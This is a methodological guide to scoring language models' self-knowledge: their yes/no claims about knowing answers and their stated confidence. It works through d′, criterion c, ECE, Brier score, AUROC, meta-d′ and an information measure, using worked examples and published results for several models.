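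"Knows" can mean that the model gives the right answer under at least one wording, under most wordings or under all of them. If it correctly answers "Chicago" under 3 of 10 wordings, a "No" to the knowledge claim is wrong by the first standard and right by the other two. The experimenter should choose a standard before seeing the claims. "Most wordings" is a sensible default, because a single right answer may be a guess and a single wrong one may come from awkward wording. Kim and colleagues found that their labels became fairly stable at about ten rewordings. If rewording every question that many times is impractical, the experimenter can use a random sample that includes both correct and wrong answers.

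### Refusals and "I don't know"

If a model replies "I don't know" to the answer query, it has given no answer to grade. Dropping these questions would exclude the ones on which a model's reports about its own knowledge matter most.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 250 wrongly and replies "I don't know" to 150. In separate calls, it denies knowing the answer to 100 of the questions it got wrong and 140 of those it declined. If the experimenter drops the declined questions, the model appears to recognise 40% of its failures (100 of 250). Counting them as failures raises this to 60% (240 of 400). Dropping declined questions, like dropping unreadable replies, also raises measured accuracy (here from 60% to 71%), and a model that often replies "I don't know" is then graded on a different set of questions from one that rarely does.

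However, a refusal doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) let models answer or abstain, then made them guess wherever they had abstained. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions. Its forced guesses supplied 53% of all its correct answers, and the reported rates imply that about 36% of those guesses were right.

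The simplest way to reduce refusals is to add "Always give your best guess" to every version of the answer query. If some remain, the experimenter can count them as not correct when scoring forecasts of whether the model will answer correctly, and report how many there were. Scoring again without the refused questions shows how much this choice affects the results.

When a model refuses to answer, the retrospective query contains no answer to rate. Şenol and colleagues told 14 models to give a confidence of 0 if they had given no answer. The models did so in 6.9% to 79.6% of their abstentions, depending on the model. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet often gave 0.95 to 0.98 instead, which probably expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. Confidence stated after a refusal breaks the alignment rule, so the experimenter should leave it out of retrospective calibration.

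Refusals can also be hard to recognise. The grader in *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, too often labelled wrong answers as "not attempted". A stricter prompt raised its agreement with human experts on this distinction from 75% to 98% for one model. Under the new prompt, invented excuses, such as a claim that no clear records exist, count as incorrect. When matching answers to confidence, it is better to check only whether the reply proposes an answer. "I'm not sure, but maybe Chicago" proposes one, so the experimenter can grade it.

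### How many questions are enough

The number of wrong answers usually limits a study's precision more than the total number of questions does. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for 1,000 questions. They are calculated for an AUROC of 0.75 and a model that claims to know half of the answers it gets wrong.

| Wrong answers | Margin for AUROC | Margin for the yes rate on wrong answers |
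|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.09 | ±22 points |
| 70 | ±0.05 | ±12 points |
| 200 | ±0.03 | ±7 points |
| 500 | ±0.03 | ±4 points |

About 100 wrong answers is a reasonable minimum for a single model, and 200 is better. Getting 200 wrong answers takes nearly 2,900 questions at 93% accuracy but only 1,000 at 80%, so using a harder question set usually takes less work than using a larger one. Comparing two models requires more wrong answers because both scores are uncertain. With 200 wrong answers each, the margin of error for the difference between their AUROCs is about ±0.05, or somewhat less if the two models' confidence tends to rise and fall on the same questions.

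Grading errors also distort results more when wrong answers are rare. If a model gets 930 of 1,000 questions right and the grader rejects 2% of those correct answers, it adds about 19 correct answers to the 70 wrong ones. About 21% of the rejected answers are then correct. Checking all 89 by hand takes an hour or two and removes the errors that would lower the AUROC most.

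## Scoring the yes/no claims

Once the experimenter has graded the answers, each question falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model answered correctly and whether it claimed to know the answer. Every score for the claims is calculated from the two-by-two table of the number of questions in each group.

The table below shows Gemini 3 Flash's results on TriviaQA as counts per 10,000 questions, converted from the percentages that Park and colleagues published in February 2026.

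| | Claimed to know | Claimed not to know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 8,987 | 281 | 9,268 |
| Answered wrongly | 647 | 85 | 732 |
| Total | 9,634 | 366 | 10,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the claim matched the outcome, here (8,987 + 85) / 10,000, or 90.7%. The yes rate is the share on which the model claimed to know, 96.3%. The columns also give two failure rates. Gemini was wrong on 647 of the 9,634 questions it claimed to know (6.7%) and right on 281 of the 366 it claimed not to know (77%).

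Raw agreement overstates a model's self-knowledge if the model mostly says no to hard questions or yes to easy ones. When Park and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, questions in Korean, it answered only 1.8% correctly. Its claims about whether it knew the answer were still right 95.1% of the time, because it nearly always said no.

To measure sensitivity, the experimenter calculates the yes rate within each row of the table instead. Gemini claimed to know 97.0% of the answers it got right (8,987 of 9,268) and 88.4% of those it got wrong (647 of 732). These are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in signal detection theory, the branch of statistics this method comes from. A model with no self-knowledge would have the same yes rate in both rows, however often it said yes and however easy the questions were.

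### From two yes rates to d′

Subtracting one yes rate from the other gives 8.6 points for Gemini, but the size of such a gap depends on where it falls. A model that says yes to nearly everything has little room for a gap. Type-2 d′ tries to remove this effect by converting each rate to a z-score before subtracting:

d′ = z(yes rate when correct) − z(yes rate when wrong)

The z-score of a rate is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

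The formula follows from simple assumptions about how a model might produce its claims. Suppose each question produces an internal signal of knowing, and the model says yes when the signal exceeds a threshold k. Suppose also that the signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of m₁ for questions the model gets right and m₀ for those it gets wrong. The z-scores of the two yes rates are then m₁ − k and m₀ − k. Subtracting them cancels k and leaves m₁ − m₀, the distance between the means of the two distributions. If these assumptions hold, d′ does not depend on how readily the model says yes.

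For Gemini, z(0.970) is 1.88 and z(0.884) is 1.20, so d′ is 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same accuracy but answered yes much less often. It claimed to know 82.20% of the answers, and 4.35% of those were wrong, or 3.58% of all questions. Since it got 6.81% of all questions wrong, its yes rate on wrong answers was 3.58 / 6.81, or 52.5%. The same steps give 84.4% for correct answers. Its d′ is 1.01 − 0.06, or 0.95, which is higher than Gemini's even though its raw agreement was nearly nine points lower.

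The threshold can explain that deficit. If Claude kept its sensitivity (d′) at 0.95 but said yes to 97.0% of its correct answers, as Gemini did, the formula implies it would say yes to about 82% of its wrong ones. Its raw agreement would then rise from 81.9% to 91.6%, slightly above Gemini's.

The criterion c measures the threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) define it in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* as minus the average of the two z-scores, so it is negative for a model that leans towards yes and positive for one that leans towards no. They use it to study when models decide to act, and their opening example shows why one score is not enough. On a test of when to call a software tool, two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples.

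The next table gives both scores for the models Park and colleagues tested, before any training on the task. The two yes rates and c follow from the percentages they report.

| Model | Accuracy | Raw agreement | Yes when correct | Yes when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 52.5% | 0.95 | −0.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 95.3% | 76.8% | 0.94 | −1.2 |
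| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 88.4% | 0.68 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 61.7% | 47.9% | 24.3% | 0.64 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 0.29 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 53.3% | 58.3% | 50.4% | 0.20 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.7% | 49.6% | 16.7% | 12.2% | 0.20 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5% | 52.8% | 19.8% | 18.6% | 0.04 | +0.9 |

A d′ of 0 means no sensitivity. Park and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as low, around 1 as moderate and above 2.5 as nearly perfect. With a threshold midway between the two distributions, a model with a d′ of 1 would say yes to 69% of its correct answers and 31% of its wrong ones. With a d′ of 2.5, the figures would be 89% and 11%. By this standard the best commercial models were moderate, and Gemma's claims were almost no guide to whether its answers were correct. The commercial models date from late 2025 and their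 developers have since replaced them, so the table is more useful as a worked example than as a ranking of current models.

Most of the small open models tended to answer "No". Some of this may come from a bias towards the word itself rather than caution about claiming knowledge. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "No" meant going ahead. For four of the models, this bias accounted for most of their apparent caution, while the other twelve remained cautious without it. An experimenter can run the same check by adding a reversed question, such as "Is the answer to this question something you don't know?"

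### How free of bias is d′?

Park and colleagues call their evaluation "bias-controlled", which is true only if the two distributions are normal and equally spread. Fleming and Lau regard that assumption as highly problematic for second-order judgements. They cite a mathematical result showing that, in tasks with two possible responses, the confidence signals for correct and wrong responses cannot have normal distributions of equal spread if the evidence behind the responses does. They also cite simulations by Evans and Azzopardi in which type-2 d′ changed with the tendency to report high confidence, although it should not depend on that tendency.

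For example, an observer might have to decide whether a signal came from a distribution centred on +1 or one centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers according to the sign of the signal, is right 84% of the time, and claims to be confident whenever the signal is far enough from zero.

| Distance from zero needed to claim confidence | Share of trials claimed | Yes when correct | Yes when wrong | Type-2 d′ |
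|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 97.0% | 85.5% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 82.2% | 42.1% | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 59.4% | 14.3% | 1.30 |

The observer's information is the same in every row, yet d′ rises by more than half as the claims become stricter.

In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on large human datasets, leaving out type-2 d′ because it rests on wrong distributional assumptions. The tested measures were not free of bias either. The five that do not correct for task performance all shifted by an average of 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations when Rahnev recoded the same confidence ratings to be higher or lower.

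Park and colleagues have a practical reason for using d′ anyway. The usual alternative in psychology, meta-d′, needs a task with two possible responses, and an open-ended question has any number of them. Type-2 d′ needs only a yes or no and a grade. The objection is also somewhat weaker for open-ended questions like "Which city does David Soul come from?", because the mathematical result about two-response tasks doesn't carry over to them directly. But there is still no reason to expect equal spreads, so that assumption needs to be tested.

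Cacioli compared the spreads for correct and wrong answers in four open models, using token confidence in the answer rather than yes/no claims. Confidence above a cutoff counts as a yes. If we plot the z-score of the yes rate on correct answers against the z-score of the yes rate on wrong ones, for many cutoffs, normal distributions give a straight line. Its slope is the spread for wrong answers divided by the spread for correct ones, so equal spreads give a slope of 1. The lines were very straight, which supports the assumption of normal distributions, but on TriviaQA the slopes ranged from 0.78 for Mistral 7B to 1.18 for the base version of Llama 3 8B.

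Because Mistral's slope is 0.78, its d′ falls as the cutoff becomes more lenient. From Cacioli's figures, its d′ would be 1.29 at a cutoff that lets through 10% of its wrong answers and 0.72 at one that lets through 90%. Llama has the opposite asymmetry, so its d′ would rise from 1.38 to 1.84. The two models would look almost equally sensitive at the strict cutoff and very different at the lenient one.

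This matters for the comparison between Gemini and Claude because their thresholds were so far apart. If both models' claims had Mistral's slope, Gemini would score 0.94 and Claude 0.96 at a common threshold that let through half of the wrong answers, and nearly all of Claude's 0.27 advantage would disappear. With Llama's slope, the advantage would grow to 0.48. Nobody has measured the slope for either model's claims, so we can't tell from the published scores which model is more sensitive. The comparison between GPT 5.2 and Gemini is more reliable because their thresholds were closer together.

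Estimates of the slope also depend on the analysis. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) had earlier estimated Mistral's slope at 0.57 from the same answers, but it used the grader before it was corrected and grouped the confidence scores differently.

A single yes/no query gives only one point on the line, too few to find its slope. Asking for the claim again with stricter wording, such as adding "and are sure", can provide a second. The slope is the change in z-score on correct answers divided by the change on wrong ones. This works only if the new wording moves nothing but the threshold, and even then two points give only a rough estimate.

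Where token probabilities are available, the experimenter can check the assumption by ranking answers on D, the share of the yes-or-no probability that falls on yes. If the distributions are normal with equal spread, a d′ of 0.64 implies an AUROC of 67.5%, and Park and colleagues measured 67.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. For the 1.5B model, however, they measured 67.2% where d′ implies 55.6%. Its yes/no replies therefore understate how well D tracks its correctness. The replies also rank it below the 3B model, even though the 3B model's measured AUROC was lower, at 60.1%.

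The statistic d′ controls for bias much better than raw agreement does, but it is reliable only for comparing models with similar thresholds. The experimenter should always report c, or the two yes rates, alongside it.

### Accuracy, and what a strong model gets wrong

Fleming and Lau warn that the same person will appear to have more metacognitive sensitivity on an easy task than on a hard one. Rahnev confirmed this for the five uncorrected measures, which rose on average by 1.3 to 3 standard deviations from the hardest condition to the easiest. Type-2 d′ has no correction for performance either. In Park and colleagues' table, the commercial models were right on 85% to 93% of questions and the open models on 36% to 54%, so part of the difference in d′ between the two groups may come from how easy the questions were for each group.

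The human pattern may not hold for language models. Llama 3.2 3B answered slightly more questions correctly than Qwen2.5 7B, but its d′ was less than a third as high. On TriviaQA, Cacioli found that the most accurate of the four models had the least informative token confidence. On a second set of questions, Cacioli found no relationship between accuracy and informativeness.

The best precaution is to compare models at similar accuracy by giving the stronger one harder questions. The experimenter should choose these questions by how other models did on them, not by the tested model's own answers. Randomly discarding some of the stronger model's correct answers would equalise the accuracies but would not change d′, because it leaves both yes rates unchanged.

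A strong model also gives few wrong answers. On 1,000 questions, Gemini would get about 73 wrong and claim to know 65 of them, so its d′ would depend largely on the eight where it said "No". If it said "No" to five more of the 73, its d′ would rise from 0.65 to 0.96, equal to Claude's.

Rahnev excluded people who gave the same confidence response on more than 85% of trials, because their scores can be unstable. That rule would remove Gemini, GPT 5.2 and Llama 3.2 3B from the table. A large question set makes the rule less necessary, but it doesn't fix another problem with extreme rates. When a model says yes to almost every correct answer, that rate can hardly rise, so differences in d′ come mainly from how often the model says yes to wrong answers. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in a test of whether models could tell word pairs they had generated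 from pairs they had been given. Hit rates were at the ceiling, and the paper cautions that d′ reflected how conservatively the models responded rather than how sensitive they were.

When either rate is 0 or 1, d′ is undefined, since z(0) and z(1) are infinite. The usual fix is Hautus's log-linear correction, which Cacioli used. It adds 0.5 to the number of yeses in each row and 1 to the row's total. Suppose a model claims to know 40 of its 80 correct answers and none of its 20 wrong ones. The corrected rates are 40.5/81 and 0.5/21, or 50% and 2.4%, and d′ is 1.98. With ten times as many questions and the same pattern, d′ would be 2.81. The corrected score therefore depends partly on sample size, and it would be fairer to report the smaller study's d′ as "at least 2".

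The correction can also make d′ positive when the claims contain no information. If a model says yes to all 100 questions and answers 80 correctly, the corrected yes rates are 80.5/81 for correct answers and 20.5/21 for wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.52. The rates differ only because the correction lowers the rate more for the smaller group. When a model gives the same reply to every question, it is better to report d′ as undefined and print the counts.

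### Putting an interval on d′

A standard approximation gives the squared standard error of d′ as the sum of one term for each row:

SE² = p₁(1 − p₁) / (n₁h₁²) + p₀(1 − p₀) / (n₀h₀²)

Here p₁ is the yes rate on the n₁ correct answers, p₀ is the yes rate on the n₀ wrong ones, and h₁ and h₀ are the heights of the normal curve at the z-scores of those rates. For Gemini on 1,000 questions, the term for correct answers is about 0.007 and the term for wrong answers is about 0.038, so the 73 wrong answers contribute about 85% of the squared standard error. The standard error is 0.21, and the 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 1.06.

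With 1,000 questions, the margin would be about ±0.31 for Claude and about ±0.52 for the difference between the two models, which is too wide to detect a true difference of 0.27. With 10,000 questions, the margin for the difference shrinks to about ±0.16, which is narrow enough. But even a narrow interval does not show whether the equal-spread assumption holds.

The approximation is poor when a cell of the table has only a few answers, so it is safer to bootstrap over whole questions and recalculate d′ for each draw. When two models are compared, both should be scored on the same drawn questions, with the difference in d′ recorded for each draw, because a question that misleads one model often misleads the other. Park and colleagues used 10,000 draws to compare ways of training a model, but they published the scores for the three commercial models without intervals.

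Some draws may have a yes rate of 0 or 1, which leaves d′ undefined unless the program applies a correction. For example, if only three wrong answers in the whole set received a "No", about 5% of the draws will contain none of the three. Dropping those draws would make the interval too narrow. In such a case, it is usually more honest to report an interval for each of the two yes rates and omit d′.

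### When the failure rates matter more

Fleming and Lau point out that a bias-free measure is better only when there is a good reason to exclude bias. Researchers studying self-knowledge have such a reason. But bias matters when deciding whether to show users an answer, because a model that says yes too readily, for whatever reason, will show them more wrong answers.

Suppose a system shows an answer only if the model claims to know it. The percentages from Park and colleagues imply the following errors per 10,000 questions.

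| Model | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 1,134 | 399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 647 | 281 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 358 | 1,457 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, Gemini is the best choice, with 928 errors against 1,533 for GPT 5.2 and 1,815 for Claude. This ranking is the reverse of the ranking by d′. Claude becomes a better choice than Gemini once showing a wrong answer is about four times as bad as withholding a right one. GPT 5.2 has a higher d′ than Gemini, meaning its claims are more informative, but its lower accuracy outweighs this. It makes more errors of both kinds, so Gemini is the better choice however the errors are weighted.

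The failure rate for noes also shows whether the claims are worth using. Of every 100 answers that Claude claimed not to know, about 82 are right and 18 are wrong, so withholding them is worthwhile only if showing a wrong answer is more than 4.5 times as bad as withholding a right one. The threshold is about 3.3 for Gemini and only about 1.2 for GPT 5.2. It would make sense to ignore Claude's noes and show every answer in a trivia game, but it might not in a medical reference tool, though the experimenter would need to measure the rates again on medical questions.

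These rates don't transfer between question sets because they depend on accuracy. If Gemini kept the same yes rates of 97.0% for correct answers and 88.4% for wrong ones, but answered only 60% of a harder set correctly, the share of wrong answers among those it claimed to know would rise from 6.7% to about 38%. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate the failure rates, d′ and c, and work out how reliable the claims would be at another level of accuracy.

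## Scoring the numeric confidence

Poor calibration and poor sensitivity are separate faults, and they affect the common scores for stated confidence differently, so the same set of replies can do well on one score and badly on another.

Suppose an experimenter has graded ten answers and has the model's confidence for each (the figures are invented).

| Grade | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Correct | 95, 90, 90, 80, 60, 50 |
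| Wrong | 90, 70, 60, 40 |

The mean confidence is 72.5% and the accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 12.5 points. Ten answers are far too few for a real study, but they keep the arithmetic short.

### Expected calibration error

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

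ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

With bins ten points wide, the example gives these gaps.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 1 | 40% | 0% | 40 |
| 50–59 | 1 | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| 60–69 | 2 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| 70–79 | 1 | 70% | 0% | 70 |
| 80–89 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 20 |
| 90–100 | 4 | 91.25% | 75% | 16.25 |

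The ECE is (40 + 50 + 2 × 10 + 70 + 20 + 4 × 16.25) / 10, or 26.5 points.

That figure depends heavily on the bins. If each boundary value, such as 90, goes into the bin below, the ECE is 27.5. With bins twenty points wide it is 14.5, and with a single bin it is 12.5, the overall gap. Nearly empty bins also inflate it. If a model is right exactly 80% of the time when it reports 80, a bin with one such answer has a gap of 20 or 80 points, and 32 on average. With 100 such answers in the bin, the average gap due to chance is about 3 points.

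Dai and Wang used ten bins by default and repeated the calculation with fifteen and with bins adapted to the data. Because models tend to report the same few numbers, it is often clearer to treat each common value as its own bin and print its accuracy. Unlike ECE, this shows the direction of the error. In Dai and Wang's data, GPT-5.2 reported 95 more often than any other value and was right on 85% of those questions.

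### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence, written as a proportion, and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, and a lower score is better. In the example, the squared differences add up to 0.4725 for the six correct answers and 1.82 for the four wrong ones, so the score is 2.2925 / 10, or about 0.23. The wrong answer with a confidence of 90 contributes 0.81, over a third of the total.

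A score of 0.23 means little without a baseline. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60 for every answer scores 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so the confidence in the example is barely better than a constant. The baseline changes with accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93% of the TriviaQA questions correctly in Park and colleagues' experiment, so it could have scored 0.065 by reporting 93 every time. Comparing the Brier scores of two models with different accuracy therefore mostly shows which one answers more questions correctly. One remedy is to report the percentage by which each score falls below its own baseline (4.5% in the example).

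The Brier score combines both faults. Cacioli notes that it splits into reliability (the calibration error), resolution (how much accuracy varies with confidence) and uncertainty (the baseline). Grouping the example's answers by stated confidence gives a score of 0.1126 − 0.1233 + 0.2400, or 0.2293. A model can lower its score by correcting its average confidence or by better separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and the total doesn't show which it did.

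### AUROC

AUROC uses only the order of the confidence numbers. It is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The example has six correct and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 40 is below all six correct ones, which adds 6 to the count. The one at 60 is below four and ties with one, which adds 4.5. The one at 70 is below four, which adds 4, and the one at 90 is below one and ties with two, which adds 2. The total is 16.5, so the AUROC is 16.5 / 24, or 0.69. With so few answers the margin of error is about ±0.34, so this model might have no sensitivity.

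Subtracting 12.5 from every reported confidence lowers the mean confidence to match the accuracy. The next table shows how this changes each score and compares the results with those from always reporting 60.

| Confidence | ECE, ten-point bins | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 26.5 | 0.229 | 0.69 |
| Each number lowered by 12.5 | 23.5 | 0.214 | 0.69 |
| 60 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

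The subtraction doesn't change the order of any pair, so AUROC stays the same. Any other adjustment that preserves the order, such as halving every number, would also leave AUROC unchanged. The constant has the best possible ECE but only chance-level AUROC.

Training can also improve calibration far more than sensitivity. Park and colleagues applied an existing method, Calibration Finetuning, to three Qwen2.5 models. The 3B model's ECE fell from 73.3% to 2.1%, while its AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. ECE fell to 7.8% for the 1.5B model and 3.7% for the 7B model, and AUROC rose by about 0.03 for both.

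### What clustering does to AUROC

Three of the 24 pairs in the example are ties. If the model instead reported 90 wherever it gave 60 or more, and 50 otherwise, 16 pairs would tie and AUROC would fall to 13 / 24, or 0.54. The experimenter should also check how the software handles ties. With these coarser scores, a program that breaks ties by row order would return 0.88 if the correct answers came first in the file and 0.21 if they came last.

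Heavy clustering limits how high AUROC can be. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Dai and Wang put its overall accuracy at 78%, so about 69% of its correct answers and 65% of its wrong ones received 100. Even if the model had ordered all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC could hardly have exceeded 0.6, yet Dai and Wang report 0.79. This calculation is approximate because the published figures are averages over three datasets, but the gap is large enough to make the reported AUROC doubtful.

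Token confidence is continuous, so it rarely produces ties. Cacioli gives the clustering of stated confidence as a reason for scoring token confidence instead. This avoids most ties but measures something different, because a model's token probabilities are not a report it makes about itself.

### How meta-d′ compares monitoring with performance

AUROC doesn't correct for how well the model does the task. In a task with two possible answers, the evidence behind the answer also limits how informative the confidence can be. The earlier observer answers according to the sign of a noisy signal and is right 84% of the time. If its confidence rises with the signal's distance from zero, its AUROC is 0.80. When the signal is weaker and the observer is right only 69% of the time, its AUROC is 0.66. It uses all the available evidence in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the task.

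In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue that comparisons between models must correct for this. They recommend meta-d′, which the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012. Meta-d′ is the first-order sensitivity that an ideal observer, like the one above, would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. To see how it is calculated, suppose a model has to say whether sentences are positive or negative.

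1. Measure first-order sensitivity from the answers alone. If the model replies "positive" to 84% of the positive sentences and 16% of the negative ones, d′ is z(0.84) − z(0.16), or about 2.
2. Count how often the model gave each confidence rating when it was correct and when it was wrong, separately for its "positive" and "negative" replies.
3. Calculate the ratings that an ideal observer would give with some trial value of d′ and some trial cutoffs between the ratings.
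4. Adjust the trial values until the calculated ratings match the observed ones as closely as possible, keeping the observer's bias towards either answer the same as the model's. The d′ that fits best is meta-d′.
5. Divide meta-d′ by the d′ from the first step.

Suppose the model gives high confidence to 72% of its correct answers and 51% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 that was confident on 72% of its correct answers would be confident on 27% of its wrong ones. To be confident on 51% of them, it would need a d′ of 1. Meta-d′ is therefore 1, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5.

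A ratio of 1 means that the confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answer, and a lower ratio means that some of that evidence is lost. The ratio can exceed 1 if the confidence reflects evidence that the answer didn't, such as evidence that arrived later.

Servajean and Servajean tested three models on three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

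| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
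| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

On the third task, GPT-5's meta-d′ was 2.7 times DeepSeek's, but its ratio was only 1.2 times as high. GPT-5's confidence was much more informative mainly because the model did the task much better. Servajean and Servajean treat the remaining difference as inconclusive, because they can't rule out that it is too small to matter.

On the first task, GPT-5 and DeepSeek had the same d′, so the difference between their ratios reflects how well each model used the evidence when rating its confidence. Mistral's ratio fell from 0.90 on the first task to 0.69 on the third, so a model's ratio on one task may not hold on another.

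Each prompt asked for both the answer and the confidence, so these results don't come from separate elicitation. GPT-5 was also reasoning at its default level while DeepSeek's reasoning was off, so the comparison is partly between settings. The method also needs a lot of data. The researchers used 20,000 sentences for the first task and 10,000 for each of the others, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's ratio on the second task still ran from 0.81 to 0.92. They also acknowledge recent evidence that the ratio depends partly on task performance and on a general tendency towards high confidence.

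### Decoupling in the score

In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a closely related ratio for language models. The model answers a question and then expresses its confidence in that answer. The researchers estimate the model's ability from its answers alone, then calculate how much ability it would need to produce the same pattern of answers and confidence if its metacognition were optimal. The ratio is the second figure divided by the first. The decoupling happens entirely in the scoring, not through separate elicitation, so carry-over from the answer to the confidence would still affect the result.

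To create two-choice questions, they paired the correct option of each multiple-choice question with each wrong option and presented every pair in both orders. They used eight datasets, ranging from mathematics to business ethics.

As evidence that the method works, they report that its scores hardly change between datasets. When GPT-3.5 stated its confidence in reply to a plain prompt, its ratio was between 0.319 and 0.328 on all eight datasets. The ratio's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.009, compared with 0.63 for ECE, 0.40 for the Brier score and 0.73 for AUROC.

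This is weak support, because a score that returned the same number for every dataset would vary even less and measure nothing. The agreement is also closer than random variation should allow, because the business ethics set has only about 100 questions, which make about 600 pairs, and Servajean and Servajean's intervals were several hundredths wide on either side even with 10,000 trials. The AUROC figure is odd too, because AUROCs that all lay between 0.5 and 1 couldn't have a coefficient of variation above about 0.4. Either GPT-3.5's confidence was much worse than chance on some datasets, or the calculation differed from the usual one.

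The ratio also depended strongly on how the researchers obtained the confidence. GPT-4 averaged 0.36 when it stated a number and 0.72 when they measured how consistent its sampled answers were. With stated numbers, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B differed by only 0.11. Such a ratio therefore reflects both the model and how its confidence was measured.

### Does meta-d′ work for factual questions?

Park and colleagues rule out meta-d′ for open questions because it needs a two-choice task. Other researchers have used it, or a measure with the same name, more widely.

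Dai and Wang report meta-d′ for four-option questions and for mathematics problems with open answers, but their formula gives the type-2 d′ used for yes/no claims, counting confidence above a cutoff as a yes. They divide it by a first-order d′ calculated from the same confidence scores, split at a different cutoff, so their ratio compares two cutoffs rather than confidence with task performance. The advantage they found for the 0–20 scale doesn't rest on the ratio alone, because the type-2 d′ was also higher on that scale for all seven models.

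*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the ratio to Llama 3 8B's answers to 3,000 TriviaQA questions on four subjects. The model answered the questions twice, once with its parameters stored at full 16-bit precision and once with them quantised, or compressed to about five bits each. The rankings of subjects by ratio in the two versions had a correlation of zero. Arts and literature had the lowest ratio in the compressed version (0.61) and the highest in the full-precision version (1.54). Both versions ranked the subjects identically by AUROC.

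The paper traces the instability to the denominator, d′, which for arts fell from 0.89 to 0.56 between the two versions. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies any change. The AUROC rankings matched partly by luck, because three of the four AUROCs in the 16-bit version were within 0.012 of each other and each had a margin of error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05.

In the current version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli abandons the ratio for open questions because calculating it requires treating "correct" and "wrong" as if they were the two responses. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. The remaining variation reflects how unequally confidence is spread for correct and wrong answers. In Cacioli's data, the ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the slopes that measure this inequality.

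This settles the dispute in Park and colleagues' favour, at least for the ratio as researchers have calculated it so far. An experimenter who wants a true meta-d′ can rewrite the questions with two possible answers, for example by asking whether David Soul comes from Chicago or Boston. But the rewritten questions measure a different kind of knowledge, because a model can recognise an answer it could not have produced, and a pure guess will be right half the time. The confidence query should also come after the answer and include it, because meta-d′ treats confidence as a judgement of the chosen response.

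### An information measure for open questions

Cacioli's replacement is normalised metacognitive information, based on work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. It measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct disappears once we know the confidence:

normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and I is mutual information, the average reduction in entropy. The measure is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if confidence identifies every wrong answer. The measure doesn't require a two-choice task or assume normal distributions.

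In the ten-answer example, accuracy is 60%, so H is 0.971 bits. Suppose we count a confidence of 80 or more as high. Four of the five high-confidence answers are correct, which leaves an entropy of 0.722 bits, and two of the five low-confidence answers are correct, which leaves 0.971 bits. The average is 0.846 bits, so knowing whether the confidence is high or low removes 0.125 bits, or 12.8% of the uncertainty.

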